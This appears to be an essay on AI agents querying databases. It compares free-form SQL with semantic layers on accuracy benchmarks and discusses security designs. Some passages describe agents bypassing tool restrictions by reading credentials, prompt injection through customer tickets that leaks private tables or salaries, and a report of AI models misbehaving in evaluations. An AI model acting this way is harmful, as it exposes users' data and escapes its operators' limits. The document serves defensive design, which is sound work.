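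Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The company chose which of the cases it found to describe, so they don't show how often its models behave this way. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Restricting an interface, like removing a query from a language, reduces an agent's authority only if the agent cannot achieve the same effect another way. A token left on disk gives the agent another interface, which the developer may not know about. An agent can also combine interfaces, for example by reading a secret through one and sending it out through another.

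The same applies to the shop's support agent. `get_order_status` and `refund_order` limit it well if it has no other tools. If the agent also has a shell on the machine where the MCP server runs, it may be able to read the server's database password and connect directly. A minimal database role would still limit the damage, but the agent could bypass any check the server makes before sending a query. The developer can avoid this by running the MCP server on another machine, or under an account whose files the agent can't read, and by allowing only the server to connect to the database.

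## Expressiveness and usefulness

Most of the restrictions described so far also stop an agent from answering some legitimate questions. The argument for free-form SQL starts from that cost and has four premises:

- Users ask questions that no developer foresaw.
- A smaller language can state fewer of those questions.
- The more questions an agent can state, the more useful it is.
- Making an agent safer means giving it a smaller language.

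If all four are true, a safer agent is a less useful one.

### Questions that nobody foresaw

Users ask unforeseen questions. At one bank, at least 41 percent of executives' requests to the data warehouse needed a query with a new structure.

A semantic layer gives an agent a small query language, built from definitions that a company writes for its business figures. A shop, for example, could define revenue as the sum of `amount` over all orders except refunded ones, and let users group it by month or region. The agent picks a figure and a grouping, and a program writes the SQL. If a question needs a figure or a join that nobody has defined, the agent can't ask it.

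dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, compared its product with free-form SQL on 11 questions about insurance. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the questions needed joins that the layer couldn't express. It scored zero on those three whatever the model, as dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) shows.

However, dbt Labs closed the gap quickly by asking a language model to add as few prepared tables as possible so that the layer could answer all 11 questions (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026, *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*). The model wrote three tables, and no person wrote any code. If a model can draft additions to the menu of permitted queries and a developer only has to review them, an unforeseen question may have to wait but can still be answered.

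### Questions the agent can state but gets wrong

Being able to state a question is worth little if the answer is wrong. These are recent scores for free-form SQL on difficult benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Questions over 95 databases, with hints about the data | Agentar-Scale-SQL | 81.7% |
| Spider 2.0-Lite | Questions over company-sized databases | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.6% |
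| Spider 2.0-AIFunc | Similar databases, with clearer questions and SQL that calls AI functions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.3% |
| LiveSQLBench | Reading and changing data | MiniMax M3 | 40.2% |

The BIRD score is the best published result that Dave and colleagues found. The Spider 2.0-Lite score comes from *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a ranking by Interfaze, which sells AI models and ranks its own first, at 52.9 percent. Employees of Snowflake, the database company whose platform the benchmark uses, helped write *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). MiniMax reported its own LiveSQLBench score, which LLM Stats lists. Newer models have come out since most of these tests and probably do better.

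Progress has been fast. When Spider 2.0 appeared, an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0 percent of its tasks, though the full benchmark differs from the Lite version. A system's score on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its score on another. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an older GPT-4 system that scored 85.3 percent on the original Spider and 55.9 percent on BIRD.

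The wording of the questions probably matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.6 percent on Spider 2.0-Lite but 69.0 percent on Spider 2.0-AIFunc, whose designers rewrote the questions to remove ambiguity.

Some answers that benchmarks mark as wrong are correct. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues found errors in 52.8 percent of the 498 BIRD questions they checked and in 66.1 percent of 121 Spider 2.0 tasks. One question concerned pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten. After they corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, CHESS's score rose from 62 to 81 percent, while another system's fell from 71 to 69 percent.

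*The 7-Table Fallacy*, by axiussdc, reports a much higher BIRD score of 94 to 95 percent, from a test of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on the benchmark's small development set. The database company MotherDuck ran the test and describes it in *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?* axiussdc argues that the result won't carry over to company data, because the test databases have only about seven tables each. The score is also hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' findings. If about half the questions in that set contain errors, a system could hardly match 94 percent of the reference answers unless the scoring was lenient or many of the errors left the results unchanged.

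Wrong answers often come from missing knowledge about the data. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports that data engineers and students scored 92.96 percent when given the benchmark's hints, which explain things such as what a code in a column means. Without the hints, people scored 72.37 percent, as Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) note in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*. GPT-4 gained almost as much from the hints, rising from 34.88 to 54.89 percent.

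### Predefined figures against free-form SQL

A semantic layer supplies that missing knowledge and also restricts what the agent can ask. Ganz and Perigaud's results combine the two effects. They ran each question 20 times, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, free SQL | Claude Sonnet 4.6, layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, free SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, layer |
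|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the layer could express | 62.5 | 100 | 51.2 | 100 |
| Three that it could not | 70.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All 11 | 64.5 | 72.7 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
| All 11, with three added tables | 90.0 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 100 |

The layer did better overall than free-form SQL even when it couldn't express three of the questions. But the model that wrote the extra tables had seen all 11 questions, so the last row shows only how well the layer handles questions that somebody has prepared for, not new ones. The test also favoured free-form SQL in one respect, because the whole schema fitted into the model's context, which wouldn't be practical for a large company.

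Much of the improvement came from better tables. Adding the three tables raised Claude's accuracy with free-form SQL by 25.5 points, and using the layer added another 8.2. GPT-5.3 Codex gained 19.6 points from the tables and 15.9 from the layer.

Two other companies found large gains without restricting the agent. Rumiantsau and Fokeev of Cube, which also sells a semantic layer, gave three models 100 questions about a retail database, first with only the schema and then with a four-kilobyte document of definitions added. Accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5 percent to 67.7–68.7 percent, and the models wrote free-form SQL both times. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports that an agent writing ordinary SQL improved from 93 to 100 percent accuracy on the data-analysis benchmark DABStep after the author moved the business definitions into a layer beside the raw tables.

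Another competitor, Bodo, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on dbt Labs' questions. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, says nobody had to model the data by hand. Several products now score at or near 100 percent, so the 11 questions can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

The restriction itself mainly changes how the agent fails. When free-form SQL fails, it tends to return a plausible but wrong number, while a semantic layer usually returns an error. Microsoft gave a similar reason for leaving text-to-SQL out of its server. A semantic layer can still return the wrong data without an error, because the model can pick revenue when a manager asks about profit. Ganz and Perigaud therefore overstate the case when they write that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87 percent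 of the questions the layer could express, and some of its failures may have been silent errors of this kind.

### A thousand questions

Whether an error message is better than a guess depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose the shop's staff ask 1,000 questions, and the developer can offer either free-form SQL or a menu of prepared queries:

| Interface | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
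| Free-form SQL | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Menu | 570 | 30 | 400 |

Count each right answer as 1, each refusal as 0 and each wrong answer as a loss of c. Free-form SQL is then worth 700 − 300c and the menu 570 − 30c. The menu is better when:

$$570 - 30c > 700 - 300c \iff c > \frac{130}{270} \approx 0.48$$

The menu is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, even though it leaves 400 questions unanswered and gives 130 fewer right answers.

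The threshold moves quickly as models improve. Here the menu stays the same and only the accuracy of free-form SQL changes:

| Right answers from free-form SQL | Menu is better if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|
| 600 | 0.08 |
| 700 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 1.35 |
| 900 | 4.71 |

At 970 right answers, free-form SQL makes no more mistakes than the menu and is better whatever a mistake costs.

The harm from a wrong answer also varies within one company. If an analyst checks every figure before using it, a wrong one wastes a few minutes. If the agent lists regular customers as new and the shop's marketing team sends them all a first-order discount, the mistake could cost far more than a correct list would have earned. A developer can therefore reasonably give the analyst free-form SQL and the marketing team a menu. As models get better at SQL, fewer menus will be needed for accuracy, and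 the remaining reason to use them will be security.

### Full SQL on limited data

Security doesn't always require a smaller language either. Compare two interfaces that the shop might offer:

| | Menu of three operations | Free-form SQL on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can send | `change_email`, `refund_any_order`, `delete_customer` | Any SQL statement |
| What it acts on | The live database | Last night's orders, without names or addresses |
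| Worst result | An attacker takes over accounts, refunds every order or deletes every customer | An attacker learns the order data or keeps the copy too busy to answer |
| What users can't do | Ask almost any question about the business | Ask about today's orders or named customers, or change anything |

The menu has few operations but gives the agent far more authority, like the language whose only command is WIPE. The operation that deleted PocketOS's data was also predefined.

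An agent that queries a copy of the data with some of it left out can't answer questions that need the missing data, but its query language doesn't rule out any questions. The administrator can choose what to leave out based on how sensitive it is, so the questions the agent can't answer may be ones that few analysts ask.

An agent can even be allowed to change data if it works on a copy. Liu and colleagues report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that on Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often. A branch is a separate version of the database that can share unchanged data with the original, so creating one requires little copying. The paper discusses using branches to let agents try out several updates. The shop's agent could also test a price correction on a branch, and a person could check the result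 before applying it to the live database.

But sometimes the user needs the sensitive data. Suppose a team leader may see average pay but not individual salaries. Removing salaries from the copy makes the average impossible to compute, while leaving them in exposes each person's pay. Similarly, an agent that issues refunds eventually has to change live data. The developer then has to restrict the operations themselves, as `refund_order` does, or the form of the answers. The argument from usefulness is right in these cases, because users lose something in exchange for safety.

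### The case for open-ended access

Exploratory analysis is the strongest reason to give an agent a large query language. If a manager asks why refunds rose in November, the agent might count refunds by region, see that most came from the north, break those down by day, find that they began on the 12th, and then check whether they were mostly for large orders. Each query depends on the result of the previous one. A developer could write a predefined query for any one of these steps, but would have to guess which combinations an investigation will need.

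Liu and colleagues call this process agentic speculation. On BIRD, they let two models, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model, make more attempts at each question, in parallel or one after another. The success rate rose by 14 to 70 percent. Both models are old and fairly weak, so stronger ones may gain less from extra attempts.

Exploration can also work without elaborate software around the model. In the Spider 2.0-AIFunc tests, the agent had a shell for reading descriptions of the database, a tool that ran any SQL, and a way to signal that it had finished. Three frameworks with extra components for finding the right tables did no better with the same model.

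Liu and colleagues propose a query language that can express more than SQL. An agent investigating the effect of tariffs on electronics could ask for any table, column or row whose meaning is close to "electronics", which SQL can't express. It could also attach a plain-language note stating its goals and how exact the answer must be, so that the database could do less work by returning an estimate. They acknowledge that sharing what one user's agent has learned with another user's agent raises privacy problems.

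Some of this exploration makes up for poor documentation, since the agent sent fewer queries when it had hints about the data. A menu with good descriptions would provide some of the same help.

Datadog Security Labs, which described the flaw in Anthropic's PostgreSQL server, concluded that business needs and traditional security measures are "often at odds" because agents often need more open-ended tools than parameterized queries.

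### The case for deliberately limited agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that restricting agents makes them less useful, but favor security. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection, and ask which useful agents developers can build safely today. Their main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

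The simplest design in "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, sometimes filling in values in a template, and never sees the results, so instructions hidden in the data can't influence it. The paper acknowledges that for an assistant that searches a user's files, this design moves most of the work to whoever writes the actions and loses most of the benefit of using a language model.

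One of their case studies is an agent that answers questions from SQL databases and analyses the results in Python. In the unprotected version, the model writes a query, reads the rows, and keeps revising its SQL and Python before answering. Anyone who can put text into the database can therefore try to take over the agent. In the safer version, the model writes the query and the Python code in advance, and ordinary software then runs both without passing any rows to the model.

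The safer agent can still produce a table or a chart, but it can't judge whether the data answers the question. Agentic speculation depends on that judgment. An agent investigating November's refunds would have to plan every step before seeing the first result.

The two positions conflict less if developers distinguish between kinds of data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow a result to reach the main model if a program has confirmed that it can't contain an instruction, for example because it is a number. In the shop's `orders` table, the ids, dates and amounts are safe, and so are statuses if the shop's own software sets them. An agent could explore these columns freely without encountering hostile text. The messages in `tickets` and customers' names and addresses could contain hostile text because strangers wrote them.

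### A menu first, free-form SQL second

Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the semantic layer where it covers a question and free-form SQL for the rest. They didn't test the combination, but their figures allow a rough estimate. On the original tables, the layer correctly answered all eight questions it could express. If the models used free-form SQL only for the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get 91.8 percent of all answers right and GPT-5.3 Codex 100 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for either model using free-form SQL alone. This assumes that the models always recognise when the layer can't express a question.

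In the example of 1,000 questions, the agent could try free-form SQL on the 400 that the menu refused. If 70 percent of those answers were right, it would add 280 right answers and 120 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 2.33 times the benefit of a right one. The refused questions are probably harder than average, though, and if only half the answers were right, the limit would fall to 1. Marking these answers as unchecked should reduce the harm, since users would know which ones to verify.

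Adding a free-form tool as a fallback improves accuracy but does not by itself improve security, because an attacker who controls the agent can call that tool directly. The tool should therefore connect under its own role with few permissions, or require a person's approval before it runs.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it impractical for users to approve each query from a SQL agent, because the number of approvals grows with every question and every revision. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 12.67 queries per task, so a user would face about a dozen prompts for one answer, and Claude Code's users and testers readily approved such prompts. It is better to ask for approval before the agent switches to free-form access, when the user can decide once whether the task justifies that access to a particular set of tables.

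### Permissions that narrow during a task

Another mixed design applies the principle about untrusted text. The agent starts with broad permissions and loses some of them when it reads something a stranger wrote. Suppose the manager's agent can send free-form read-only SQL and write emails. The program that runs its tools checks which columns each result contains, and as soon as a result includes `message` from `tickets`, it withdraws the email tool and access to `staff` for the rest of the session. If the agent then obeys a command hidden in the ticket, it has little access left to misuse. In the Supabase demonstration, such a rule would have stopped the assistant from reading the private table and writing its contents into the ticket.

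The order of events matters because an agent that reads salaries before a hostile ticket already has the salaries in its context. Instructions in the ticket could then lead the agent to put the salaries in its reply, for example inside a link that sends them to the attacker when the manager clicks it. To prevent this, the program would have to refuse the ticket, remove the salaries from the context, or filter the reply.

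Restricting an agent's commands also blocks legitimate work. An agent that has read the week's tickets can no longer email a summary to a colleague, even if the manager wants it to, though the manager could send the summary by hand.

For some tasks, the developer can avoid the loss by dividing up the work. Suppose the manager asks which customers complained about late deliveries and how much they have spent. A program can give each ticket to a separate model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. The program then passes the customer numbers from the tickets marked yes to a query that adds up their orders. Malicious text in a ticket can cause a wrong answer for that ticket, but it can't affect any other ticket or run a query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern map-reduce. Because no model sees all the complaints together, the agent won't notice if half of them mention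 the same delivery driver.

### A measured price

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tests a mixed design that lets the model write SQL but gives it a company's approved definitions and the user's access rule. A validator then checks each query for forbidden joins, missing filters and rows outside the user's permissions. If a query fails, the model gets a list of the problems and up to three chances to fix it or decline to answer. On 100 questions about invented car-dealership data, GROUND used about five times as many tokens as plain text-to-SQL and took 1.3 times as long.

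GROUND returned no query that broke the access rules, with any of four models. A version that had the definitions but no validator broke them on 35 to 47 percent of questions. The comparison favors GROUND, because the other version was never given the access rule and GROUND's validator used the same checks as the scoring. Row-level security in the database could have enforced the rule without the extra tokens. But GROUND also checks the definitions themselves, such as whether "revenue" leaves out the right orders, which database permissions don't cover. Even the strongest model sometimes failed to decline a question about a figure that nobody had defined.
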